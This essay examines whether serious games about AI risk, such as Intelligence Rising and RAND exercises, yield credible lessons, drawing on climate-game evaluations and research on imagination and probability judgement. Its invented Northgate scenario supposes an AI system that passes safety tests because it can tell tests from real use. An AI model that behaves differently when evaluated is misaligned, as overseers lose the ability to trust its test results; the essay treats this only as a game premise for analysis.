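# Can serious games make AI-risk insights credible to AI researchers and policymakers?

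## What is a serious game about AI risk, and what would make its lessons credible?

A serious game is one that people play to teach, explore or test something, not mainly for entertainment. Armies have the longest experience with them. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces the wargame back to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, and business schools, medical trainers and diplomats have since taken up the method. In serious games about AI risk, players take the parts of presidents, ministers, company heads or sometimes AI systems, and make decisions over a few imagined years in which AI becomes far more powerful. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the American policy research organisation has run hundreds of such simulations.

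Games are appealing because they offer a few hours of something like experience of a world with very advanced AI, which nobody can observe. *Intelligence Rising* is a game that began at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the first purpose stated on its page is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". But a risk can feel more or less plausible than the evidence warrants.

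### One turn of play

Here is an invented turn, with invented companies. Its order of play follows the format that Avin and colleagues describe.

Four people sit around a table. One plays the president of the United States, who wants to stay ahead of China and avoid a disaster before the election. Another plays China's president, who wants to close the gap. The other two run rival companies, Northgate in California and Tianlu in Shenzhen, and each wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The facilitator, who runs the game, begins by telling the players that it is 2031, AI systems do most of the programming at both companies, and unemployment is climbing. She then hands Northgate's chief executive a private note. Northgate's newest system behaves well in safety tests, but its engineers suspect this is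 because it can tell a test from real use.

The players get ten minutes to negotiate. The president presses Northgate to publish its test results, and the chief executive agrees warmly but keeps quiet about the note. Then everyone writes down secret moves. The chief executive assigns four of Northgate's five research teams to making the system more capable and one to making it safe. China's president orders spies to copy the system. In the public moves that follow, the president announces a voluntary testing agreement, and Northgate signs it.

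Someone now has to decide the results of the players' moves, a step game designers call adjudication. In this game, each research team gives its project one die, and a project succeeds if any of its dice shows a six. With four teams, the capability project has a 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, chance of success, while the safety project, with one team, has 17%. If the chief executive had moved one team from capability to safety, the chances would have been 42% and 31%. The capability project succeeds and the safety project fails. No rule covers espionage, so the facilitator judges that the theft has a one-in-three chance and rolls, and the theft succeeds.

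The facilitator reads out the updated world. It is 2033, Northgate has released its system to wide praise, and Tianlu has matched it within months, which puzzles most people. The next turn would start from there. When play ends, the facilitator holds a debrief, in which players compare the game with reality. She reveals the note and the theft. The player who was president is astonished, and asks whether a real company would have withheld that result and whether an engineer would have leaked it.

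A full game in the format Avin and colleagues ran takes four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. The game world could change a lot in that time. In one sample update, for 2035, unemployment is 17.1%, newspapers report that AGI exists, estimates of confidence in its safety range from 25% to 75%, and the first 10,000 citizens are about to reach a Chinese city on Mars. Players were asked to be realistic but not timid, with the rule of thumb that one move in ten should be something they give a 10% chance of happening. In the debrief, they were asked to record any disagreements with the facilitator's rulings, because outcomes in the free-form version of the game depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world.

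### What kind of game, and what for

People in the field use "role-play", "tabletop exercise" and "wargame" loosely, and may call one event by all three names, though each term has a different emphasis. Role-play is a method in which people take on roles and act as they think the people in those roles would. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which players in assigned roles respond to an unfolding scenario, often all on the same side. In the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played a cabinet, with two turns to deal with criminals who were exploiting a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. A wargame simulates a conflict or crisis in which human decisions shape the outcome, and it usually has an opponent who is trying to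 win. The Northgate turn is both a role-play and a wargame, even though it involves no combat. In a conversation published by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, wargamers who work there said they do not usually count a command post exercise, which uses real ships and equipment, as a wargame.

The purpose of a game matters more than its name. Elizabeth Bartels, who has co-directed RAND's Center for Gaming, describes the simplest teaching games in an essay for *The Forge*, an Australian defence education site. In a classroom version of the prisoner's dilemma, which takes ten or fifteen minutes, two students each decide whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Bartels notes that the students make their decisions in a world designed entirely by the teacher, which is fine because the game is meant to illustrate an idea the teacher already knows.

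When a game is meant to explore or test something, its designer does not yet know the answer. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, held that gaming, unlike many techniques of analysis, is not a way of solving problems, and that a good game yields better understanding instead. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), Bartels similarly advised officials who pay for wargames to try to learn from them rather than prove things with them, and said that a wargame is the wrong tool if they want a number for an answer.

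AI-risk games often try to teach and explore at once. Avin and colleagues claim both purposes, and the Cambridge centre wants its game to pass on lessons from research on AI governance and also to show how players think. These aims are awkward to combine because the designer's beliefs can shape what players do. Suppose a designer believes in race dynamics, the pressure on competing companies or states to develop AI faster and spend less effort on safety, and builds a game to teach the idea. If the players then race and the game ends badly, it is hard to tell how much of that result the designer built in. With the Northgate dice, if fives counted as well as sixes, moving one team from capability to safety would still lower the chief executive's capability by about 10 percentage points, but it would raise safety by 22 points instead of 14. A sensible player might well choose differently, and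 the designer can't determine from real AI research which version is right.

Bartels's 2020 dissertation, *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis*, sorts policy games into four types by the kind of information they produce. The types are shown here with invented AI examples.

- System exploration games draw out how the players understand a problem: who matters, what affects what. A designer might put chip makers, regulators and AI engineers in one room and watch which of them the others turn to when a dangerous system appears.
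- Alternative conditions games compare decisions when one thing in the scenario changes. Twenty groups could play the Northgate turn, ten of them under a law that requires companies to report failed safety tests, and the designer would count how many teams each chief executive assigns to safety. Of the four types this one comes closest to an experiment.
- Innovation games push players to come up with options that nobody had on the list.
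- Evaluation games put an existing plan under strain and ask the players to judge how it holds up. A government with a draft emergency plan for AI incidents would want this type.

A single afternoon with the Northgate game might be enough for system exploration. It could not show that a reporting law changes what companies do, because the game's conditions don't vary within the session. Using games for innovation also takes more patience than sponsors tend to expect. The famous examples come from the US Naval War College between the world wars, and Bartels attributes their success to staff who ran games repeatedly for years, varied the set-up, and did research between rounds.

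### Four tests of credibility

A game's lesson is credible to an audience if the audience has good reason to believe it and acts accordingly. This definition combines several things that don't always occur together, so it helps to apply four separate tests: whether players engage with the game, whether they change their beliefs about the real world, whether people who did not play accept the result, and whether someone acts on it.

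Suppose officials at a ministry play the Northgate game. They are engaged enough to skip their coffee break, and one of them bangs the table when the theft is revealed. But the organiser asks them before and after the game how likely a leading AI company would be to hide a worrying test result from its government, and their average answer rises only from 40% to 42%. They attribute the whole episode to one devious colleague.

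Now suppose the average had risen to 65%. The after-action report, the written account of the game and its findings, goes to the ministry's scientific adviser, who was not there. She reads that companies will hide safety failures. She wants to know who wrote the secret note, how many times the group played, and whether another chief executive would have owned up. She can't find the answers in the report, so she puts it aside. Or perhaps she believes the lesson, as the players do, but nothing happens because the ministry has no power to make companies disclose anything and no bill in preparation.

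In her War on the Rocks essay, Bartels says that participants learn the most from a wargame and that no write-up can reproduce the experience. She adds that reports too often list the major findings without explaining the game's design, so new readers can't tell whether to believe them, and that sponsors who treat a game as a one-off risk seeing its results go unused. *Wargaming for Innovation* (Rubel, 2019) describes a successful case in which insight from US Navy games led to a new strategy for the Pacific, a step-by-step advance through the Mandated Islands, which Japan then held. The games did not predict the war or prescribe the new strategy, so officers with authority had to decide to accept the results and act on them.

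A game can pass a later test without passing the earlier ones. A minister can cite a game in support of a policy she already wanted, without believing the game's lesson. Rubel warns that a game designed to validate a concept that top leaders favour will validate it, whatever its merit. A game could also pass all four tests with a false lesson. Bartels sees a "very real chance" that role-playing games firmly implant something incorrect, so she wants activities afterwards to correct it. A change of mind is evidence about the player, but whether it is also evidence about AI depends on the game's validity, meaning how well its structure and results correspond to the part of the world it represents.

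### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Research on how scientific knowledge reaches decision makers helps explain why they may not use a result they believe. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), both by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, draw on studies of water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. They distinguish three judgements that people make about information. Salience is how relevant it is to a decision they face. Credibility is whether it meets their standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy, which is a narrower sense of the word than the one behind the four tests. Legitimacy is whether they see the process that produced it as unbiased and fair, with due attention to the values and concerns of everyone affected.

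They claim that information needs enough of all three, for several audiences at once, and that a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for its main audience, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries asked where the scientists from their part of the world were.

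The three can also conflict. A study that decision makers help to frame is more likely to answer their questions, but also more likely to look politically tainted. An AI game faces the same trade-off when officials help to write its scenario. The choice of roles also creates a legitimacy problem. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game shows the future from the perspective of powerful actors and leaves little room for marginalised ones. An official from a country with no role in the game could fairly object to lessons about what "the world" should do.

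Most people cannot check a technical claim for themselves. Cash and colleagues found that they instead judge it by the process, the participants and the organisation behind it. They are also more willing to accept information that others already accept. A game may therefore gain credibility because a former national security adviser took part, regardless of its mechanics.

### Two audiences

The audience makes these judgements, so AI researchers and policymakers could watch the same game and reach different verdicts. Experts and decision makers often disagree about what counts as reliable evidence, a convincing argument, a fair procedure or a proper way to express uncertainty, according to a 2003 paper by Cash's group that drew on more than 30 cases, as summarised in *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists warn officials about eruptions. There are signs of the same divide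 in national security, where *Applying Method to Madness* (Blankshain and Stigler, 2020) reports that one common response to academic social science among practitioners is deep scepticism, at times close to antagonism.

A reasonable hypothesis is that AI researchers will usually ask whether anyone ran a game under controlled conditions and what mechanism would make a system behave that way. Officials will probably ask whether the problem is theirs, who backs the exercise and what options they have. The Northgate game suggests that each audience might be hardest on the part it knows best. An AI researcher is well placed to attack the technical premise, a system that recognises tests, which came from a note that the facilitator wrote. The players produced the political result, in which a company signs an agreement and hides the evidence, and an official will have views on whether a real company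 could get away with that.

This is still a guess, and it separates the two groups a little too neatly, since some people have worked in both an AI company and a government. Evidence against it would include researchers who changed their plans after an afternoon of role-play and officials who rejected a game because nobody had run it twice.

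## Does playing a game change what people believe about a risk?

Playing the Northgate game could affect an official in several ways. She might think it more likely that AI companies hide failed safety tests, or she might think it just as likely as before but feel more alarmed. She might decide to read more about the subject, or learn that a colleague from another ministry has worried about it for years. Only the first is a change in her belief about the risk itself, and researchers seldom ask players how likely they think a risk is.

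In *Learning through games?*, Haug, Huitema and Wenzler evaluate an exercise on European climate policy. They divide the effects of such games into cognitive, relational and normative learning, which roughly cover what players know, how they understand one another, and what they think should happen. They also complain that few studies look for these effects systematically.

The measurements here come from games about climate change. Like AI risk, climate change is a contested danger that lies largely in the future, and nobody can run a trial of it. But designers of AI games have nothing like the models available to designers of climate games, which can reproduce more than a century of past data.

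### How a game might change a mind

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, give a step-by-step account of how games affect players. Both worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. They based their theory on literary criticism, neuroscience and long experience of running games, but did not test it.

Perla and McGrady begin with novels. They argue that a reader briefly believes everything on the page, then more slowly sorts fact from fiction. She sorts less thoroughly when, as with a novel, she doesn't have to act on what she reads. They cite an experiment in which students read about George Washington's rise to the presidency. Students whose version made the outcome seem uncertain took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, though they all knew it. Perla and McGrady concede that this "doesn't prove much".

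A player's position is different because she has to act. The player running Northgate as chief executive has ten minutes to assign five research teams, so she must treat the engineers' note as true, at least until the turn ends. In Perla and McGrady's terms, she suspends disbelief twice, once when she takes on the role and again when she uses it to move the story along.

She then has to live with the results. When the safety project fails, she and the other players know that she put one team on safety and four on capability, whereas in a film about Northgate the failure would be somebody else's fault. Perla and McGrady think this responsibility gives players a sense of what the real job would feel like, and that the feeling stays with them after they stop believing in the scenario.

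The players also partly wrote the story. The designer supplied the opening, but the players came up with the broken promise and the theft. Perla and McGrady believe that players remember such a story more deeply than one they have read or watched.

Finally, players say aloud in the debrief what they think they have learned. Older research on self-persuasion suggests that this matters. In the 1950s the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had some students improvise a talk in favour of an assigned opinion while others listened. On most of the topics, the speakers moved further towards the opinion than the listeners did. In a small experiment published in 1965, Janis and Leon Mann had young women who smoked act the part of a patient whose doctor tells her she has lung cancer. Other smokers heard a recording of one of these sessions. The women who played the part reported a larger drop in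 their smoking than those who only listened. The usual explanation is that people find their own arguments more convincing than other people's.

If arguing for a position moves people towards it, assigned roles may shift players' views in opposite directions. A player who spends an afternoon defending Northgate against regulation may leave a little more hostile to regulation, while the player who was president may leave a little more favourable to it, even though both took part in the same events. An organiser who reports only the average change would miss this difference, and could mistake an effect of the roles for a lesson about AI.

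### What happened in the climate games

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) evaluates World Climate, a game in which players negotiate as delegations to the UN climate talks. *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement* (Rumore, Schenk and Susskind, 2016) reports on two projects. In the New England Climate Adaptation Project, residents and officials of four coastal communities played a game about an invented town much like their own. In Institutionalizing Uncertainty, infrastructure planners and other stakeholders in Rotterdam, Singapore and Boston played a game in which they decided whether to revise plans for a new highway. In *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (Muradova and Beauvais, 2025), members of the public played an online text adventure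 alone.

| Study | Players | Control group | Chose to attend | Officials | Measures | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Climate (Rooney-Varga and colleagues) | 2,042 in 39 sessions, mostly at schools and universities | None | 56% did | Not a target group | Knowledge, feelings, stated intentions | None |
| New England towns (Rumore and colleagues) | 510 with questionnaires before and after | None described | Yes, at public workshops | Yes, local | Concern, support for town action, confidence | 140 interviews after 4–6 weeks |
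| Highway game (Rumore and colleagues) | 76 in three cities | None described | Unclear | Yes, planners and decision makers | Awareness, confidence, views on uncertainty and on whom to involve | Interviews within days |
| Text adventure (Muradova and Beauvais) | 1,738 in the UK, 1,290 in the US | Yes, an unrelated fantasy game, assigned at random | Joined a paid survey without choosing the game | No | Emotions, beliefs, policy support, petition, intention to talk | None |

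World Climate is the closest of these to an AI tabletop exercise. A session lasts between an hour and a half and three hours. After a short talk by the facilitator, six delegations negotiate over emissions and pledge to cut them. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified climate model that takes about a second to run. Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that, in their experience, the first-round pledges always fall short of the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, often leading to about 3.3°C by 2100. The players want to know why, so the facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub. The water keeps rising as long as the tap runs faster than the drain, and in the same way the level of carbon dioxide keeps rising even after emissions stop growing. Then the delegations negotiate again.

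Players knew more after the game. The share who answered the bathtub problem correctly rose from 33% to 50%, and the share who saw human activity as the main cause of climate change rose from 74% to 85%. An urgency score, which combined worry, fear, guilt, anger, alarm and personal importance, rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1. Intention to act rose from 0.81 to 0.85.

Researchers compare such changes by dividing each by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. The gains ranged from 0.20 standard deviations for hope to 0.38 for urgency, which are small effects by the usual convention. A gain of 0.38 would move a player from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile of the group's starting scores. When asked directly, 81% of players said the game had increased their motivation to address climate change a little or a lot. Such answers make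 a game seem more effective than the before-and-after scores do.

Some obvious worries about this study turn out to be minor. More than half of the players had signed up for a climate session or course, but players who had to attend for unrelated reasons showed similar gains. Only 42% of players returned a usable pair of surveys, but the authors found no sign that sessions with low response rates differed from the others. American players who opposed government regulation of markets began with less sense of urgency but gained at least as much as the rest. Their sense of urgency rose by about half a standard deviation.

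The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Part of the gain in knowledge may have come from the facilitator's talk and slides, and a lecture might have worked as well. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the game with one, and that the first survey may have primed people.

The third of players who began with the least urgency gained 0.86 of a standard deviation, and the third who began with the most gained nothing. The paper concludes that the game works best on people who start out unconcerned, since the others had little room to rise, but the pattern could also come from regression to the mean. People who score very low on one survey tend to score nearer the average on the next, whatever happens in between, because some of them scored low by chance. People who score very high tend to drop for the same reason. The low group's score rose by 0.10 and the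 high group's fell by 0.01. If the game had raised everyone by the overall average of 0.05, and regression to the mean had moved each group about 0.05 towards the middle, the figures would look almost the same. A comparison group that took both surveys without playing would have shown how much of the difference came from the game.

The New England project is better evidence about officials, because they played alongside residents and researchers followed up with them afterwards. After the game, players were more concerned about local climate risks, more inclined to think their town should act, and more confident that it could. Rumore and colleagues report these shifts as statistically significant, but with 510 people, even quite a small change could be significant. In her dissertation on the project, Rumore (2015) found that the results were largely consistent across the four towns and across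 political views. The effect was greatest on people who arrived somewhat concerned, whom she calls the "undecided middle". If AI games work in the same way, the views of officials who have barely formed an opinion should change more than those of AI researchers who have argued about the subject for a decade.

One of the partner communities was Dover, New Hampshire, a city of about 30,000 people. *Case Study* (Stein, 2014) reports a telephone poll of 100 randomly chosen residents, which project staff commissioned before any games took place. About 81% thought government decisions should take climate risks seriously, but only 34% expected those risks to carry much weight in the city's planning over the next decade. The 120 people who later played in eight workshops became more confident that Dover would act, so the gap narrowed. The poll provides a baseline for the city but not a control group,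 because nobody polled the residents again.

Some players said they had become more confident because the game showed them steps their town might take, and some because they found out that other people in town, including officials, took the problem seriously. The second reason has little to do with the fictional scenario, since a resident who spends an evening with a worried city planner gets real evidence about the planner. An AI game played by people from six ministries could change beliefs in the same way, and with good reason, even if its scenario were nonsense.

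Confidence didn't rise for everyone. New England players who had been very confident beforehand became modestly less so, and said the game had made them realise how hard adaptation would be. Regression to the mean could explain some of this too. Some planners in the highway game also lost confidence, citing inflexible institutions, too little professional capacity and persistent uncertainty. As a group, the highway game's players came to see uncertainty as a bigger complication than they had thought. One explained that uncertainty had not looked like much of a problem from their own point of view, but became a bigger one once people with other agendas and priorities were involved. These changes look more like learning than a uniform rise in concern would, because their direction depended on people's starting views, though game organisers who hope to produce alarm or resolve might count them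 as a failure.

The interviews four to six weeks later are the only evidence in this group of studies that any effect lasted more than a week. But project staff ran the interviews, and participants who enjoyed the games may have been reluctant to tell them the games had made no difference. All four towns had begun to use the project's climate projections in their planning, which Rumore and colleagues credit to the whole two-year effort, not the games alone.

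### The trial with a control group

Muradova and Beauvais ran the only one of these studies that randomly assigned people to play either a climate game or a different one. In the climate game, which takes 17 to 20 minutes, the player is her future self a century from now and makes decisions during floods, fires, drought, coastal erosion and food shortages. In the other game, the player is a would-be hero who fights winged beasts on a fictional island. Before playing, nearly everyone read the same half-page about climate change and extreme weather.

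The climate game strongly affected players' feelings. Empathic concern, a score combining how sympathetic, empathic, concerned and moved people felt, was 0.26 higher in Britain and 0.21 higher in the United States on a scale of 0 to 1. These differences are about 1.06 and 0.72 standard deviations, two or three times the largest gain in World Climate. Players also felt sadder, more anxious and more helpless.

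Playing the climate game did not detectably change people's beliefs about climate change. On a five-point scale of how sure people were that the climate is changing, British players of the climate game scored 0.02 lower than players of the fantasy game, and the margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 0.06. Most people in both groups were already fairly sure, so their scores had little room to rise. When asked how much climate change would harm them personally, people gave answers that averaged near the middle of the scale, which left plenty of room to rise, but the groups differed by only 0.07, which could easily have been chance. The game also made no detectable difference to support for three climate policies or to willingness to sign a petition. In Britain, 49% of the climate players and 48% of the fantasy players were willing to sign.

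The researchers think the average hides two opposing effects. In their analysis, empathy pushed beliefs up while something else, perhaps hopelessness, pushed them down. This explanation could be right, but it is less secure than the comparison between the two games, because the researchers could randomly assign people to a game but not to feel empathy. People who respond to a climate story with empathy may already have taken climate change seriously.

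Surveys taken before and after a game can mislead if there is no comparison group, as the British results show. Muradova and Beauvais asked people at the start and again at the end how often they intended to discuss climate change. The figure rose among those who had played the climate game, but also among those who had played a fantasy game instead. The researchers attribute most of the rise to the half-page that everyone had read. Without the fantasy group, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of the climate game. The World Climate and New England studies had no such group.

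The study with the best design found the least change in belief, but it doesn't show that multiplayer games fail. Its text adventure had first-person decisions, consequences the player could feel and a story, without other players or any discussion of the lesson. Every path also ended badly, so the player could learn little from her choices about what helps. The trial does undermine the idea that playing through a frightening future is enough by itself to change what someone believes. If World Climate and the New England games did change beliefs, the bargaining, the explanation of results or the debrief probably caused much of the change.

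### Vividness without evidence

The mechanisms that Perla and McGrady describe would work just as well if the designer had the facts wrong.

Psychologists have shown that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did, even though imagining it gave them no new information about the voters.

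In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Trying to imagine it made students think they were more likely to get the disease when its symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. The students seem to have judged their risk partly by how easily they could imagine the disease.

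Adding detail to a scenario can also mislead people by making it seem more likely. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters at a conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations during the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's estimate was higher, even though two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The forecasters judged the combination more likely because the invasion made the break in relations easier to understand.

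Scenarios in AI games are long chains of this kind. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that a system like Northgate's learns to recognise safety tests, a 50% chance that the chief executive then hides this, a one-in-three chance that a rival steals the system, and a 50% chance that the rival releases it within months. Each step seemed natural during play, but the chance of all four is 5%. A player who leaves thinking "that is how it will go" has probably made the forecasters' mistake, even if she is right to worry about each step.

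A single assumption can strongly affect what players take from a game. In June 2001, former senior American officials played Dark Winter, a real two-day exercise about a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. They had worried that too low a rate would mislead players and too high a rate would frighten them unduly. Perla and McGrady, who otherwise champion such games, say the designers got it wrong, because so high a rate made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress that he had "determined from our wargame" that public health had become a national security issue and that the country was unprepared. He may well have been right, but the desperation he described among the players came partly from the infection rate the designers had chosen, which he could not check by playing.

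The World Climate data are consistent with this worry. Players whose sense of urgency grew most also had the largest increases in intention to act, while gains in knowledge had no significant link with intention. Rooney-Varga and colleagues present this as good news for communicators, who have found that facts alone rarely motivate people. It is less reassuring if we want to know whether players had good reasons for the change, because alarm would probably have raised their intentions in the same way if the climate model had been wrong.

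Still, the text adventure is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, because it was vivid, upsetting and personal but did not change beliefs about climate change. Existing views may explain the difference. Most adults have heard about climate change for decades and have settled views on it, whereas the students had never heard of the invented disease. An official who has never thought about an AI system deceiving its testers is more like the students. If existing views do explain the difference, vividness would be most dangerous for the people who seem to have the most to learn from a game.

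### Correcting a failure to imagine

Defenders of games have a good reply, which the disease experiment supports. If people underrate dangers that are hard to picture, then someone who could not picture a dangerous AI system may have underestimated the risk before playing. A game that helps her picture one would remove that bias. Perla and McGrady argue similarly that leaders too easily dismiss events that conventional wisdom treats as too improbable to prepare for, and that living through the consequences, even in play, makes such events harder to dismiss.

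Their remedy could nevertheless mislead players about probabilities. They want designers to choose events by how serious the consequences would be and to worry less about how likely the events are. That is sensible for rehearsing a crisis, just as a fire drill is useful even if fires are rare. But such a game is a poor way to learn how likely the events are, and players may still use it to judge that.

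A game also can't help players imagine a failure that its designers didn't imagine themselves. Perla and McGrady describe a "sanitary fantasy" in which everyone behaves decently and the equipment works. Their example is a game about the Iraq war whose designers leave out anything like the prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib because they can't bear to imagine it. Designers of an AI game who think constantly about deceptive systems might leave out a dull failure, such as a regulator losing its funding. Players would then picture the danger of deception more clearly, but the danger of a weakened regulator less clearly.

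Players may raise their estimate of a risk because the game showed them something they had overlooked, or only because it made the risk vivid. The rise alone doesn't show which happened, so an organiser would need more information. Before the game, she could ask players to list every way a leading AI company might come to conceal a dangerous result. If the game fills gaps, players who didn't list the route it depicts should change their estimates most, while those who had already considered that route and given it fair weight should hardly change theirs. If the second group changes just as much, the game has probably affected them through vividness, because they learned nothing new from it.

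She could also ask each half of the group a different question afterwards. One half would estimate the chance that a leading company conceals a failed safety test within five years, for any reason. The other half would estimate the chance that it does so because the chief executive fears a Chinese rival, as in the game. If the second estimate is higher, players are making the same error as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

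A third check needs more groups and more money. Some groups would play a scenario in which the company hides the result, and others would play an equally detailed one in which an engineer leaks it and the government steps in. Other participants would play nothing and read a plain one-page list of both possibilities. If players come to see whichever ending they played as more likely, imagining it is driving the change. If players and readers all end up with much the same estimate, the information is driving the change, and a page of text would have been cheaper. None of the climate studies described here made this comparison.

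Organisers can also watch how players respond when a premise changes. Someone who learned from Dark Winter that an epidemic overwhelms the health service when each patient infects ten others should be less alarmed on hearing that the true figure is three, while someone who remembered only the horror would stay as alarmed as before. Players are better off leaving a game with a question about whether its scenario is credible than leaving convinced. President Clinton had that question after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism. According to a book by Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg that Perla and McGrady cite, the novel disturbed him so much that he asked intelligence experts to assess its credibility.

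The bathtub problem in World Climate offers the cleanest test because it has a right answer. Carbon dioxide keeps accumulating while emissions exceed removals, and more players understood this after the game than before. An AI game could include similar lessons, such as that several events together are never more likely than any one of them, or how to calculate what four research teams can achieve compared with one under stated odds. But there is no known right answer to whether a real chief executive would hide the engineers' note, so a large change in players' estimates of that could be an improvement or a mistake.

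## Who has played Intelligence Rising, and what did they take from it?

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and acted out an AI future there with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. According to CSER, it "did not end well". Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the role-play without fixed rules. They and a few colleagues wrote the first structured version in 2019, during a five-day workshop in Oxford. They revised it early in 2020 and moved it online that spring, when the pandemic began. Groups started playing in person again in 2022.

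### The rules

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game for four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments. The other two play technology companies, usually one from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once.

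A team can take two policy actions per turn. An action can be anything the players think of, from a treaty to a naval blockade, but with only two, they have to prioritize. For example, the US holds an election every second turn, and a president who uses both actions to try to win it has none left for AI.

Each team also divides its AI research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. In the online version, one branch of the tree covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change life as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team can build it as AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals, or as a broad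 collection of AI services.

The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, which roughly stand for influence, military strength and hacking ability. These scores and dice rolls help determine whether a policy action works. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, it may have to pass an extra check that represents opposition in Congress. New AI products also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can use their actions to reduce. If nobody deals with them, a score for global stability falls. As in the Northgate game, the facilitator judges whatever the rules don't cover. Facilitators differed, for example, in how they judged the safety of an advanced AI system.

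Teams can keep their policy actions and research secret, so they can cheat on agreements. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply or try to break the treaty. Cheating is harder if the teams put effort into inspections when they wrote the treaty.

When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, for example, the chance of a good ending is 70% when one team deploys, 49% (0.7 × 0.7) when two do, and 34% when three do. Under this rule, a race that several teams finish together is more dangerous than one with a single winner, regardless of how the players treat each other.

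### Who played

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They left out games that used a set of rules about policy that the team introduced in 2023.

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks or NGOs | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Training courses outside universities | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
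| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Its conferences hosted only five of the games, but those games had 20 to 60 players each, while the others usually had 8 to 12. Based on those figures, somewhere between a fifth and a half of all players took part at these conferences.

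Most groups had a strong connection to AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work, and 14 more included at least a couple of people from one of these categories. People heard about the game by word of mouth, so the groups tended to come from the same social circles.

Policymakers are harder to identify among the players. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) list all 43 games in an earlier version of the paper, and they don't label any client as a government. Some officials may have played at a think tank or a conference, but the study has no group of officials whose reactions we could compare with those of AI researchers.

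None of the games took place in China. Eight were fully online, 21 were in the United Kingdom and seven were in the United States. Players came mostly from Europe and the United States and were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, but the facilitators were not sure that players who felt confident in a role played it accurately. They noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

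### How the facilitators drew their lessons

The study's results come from what three facilitators remember. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them together. After each game, they were supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage and competition for researchers. They did this for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client.

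The team used structured elicitation to collect the facilitators' views. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator the forms from his own games. Each then answered three questions alone: what decision makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how his own views had changed. The three then met, put their answers on virtual sticky notes and sorted them into clusters.

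It was sensible to have the facilitators answer alone first, because this kept them from copying one another on the day. But they had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They had also designed the game and later wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Another weakness is that the paper gives few counts. It mostly describes events as happening in "most games" or "quite a few games", and the facilitators would have struggled to be more exact because there was no form for 26 of the 43 games.

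### What happened in the games

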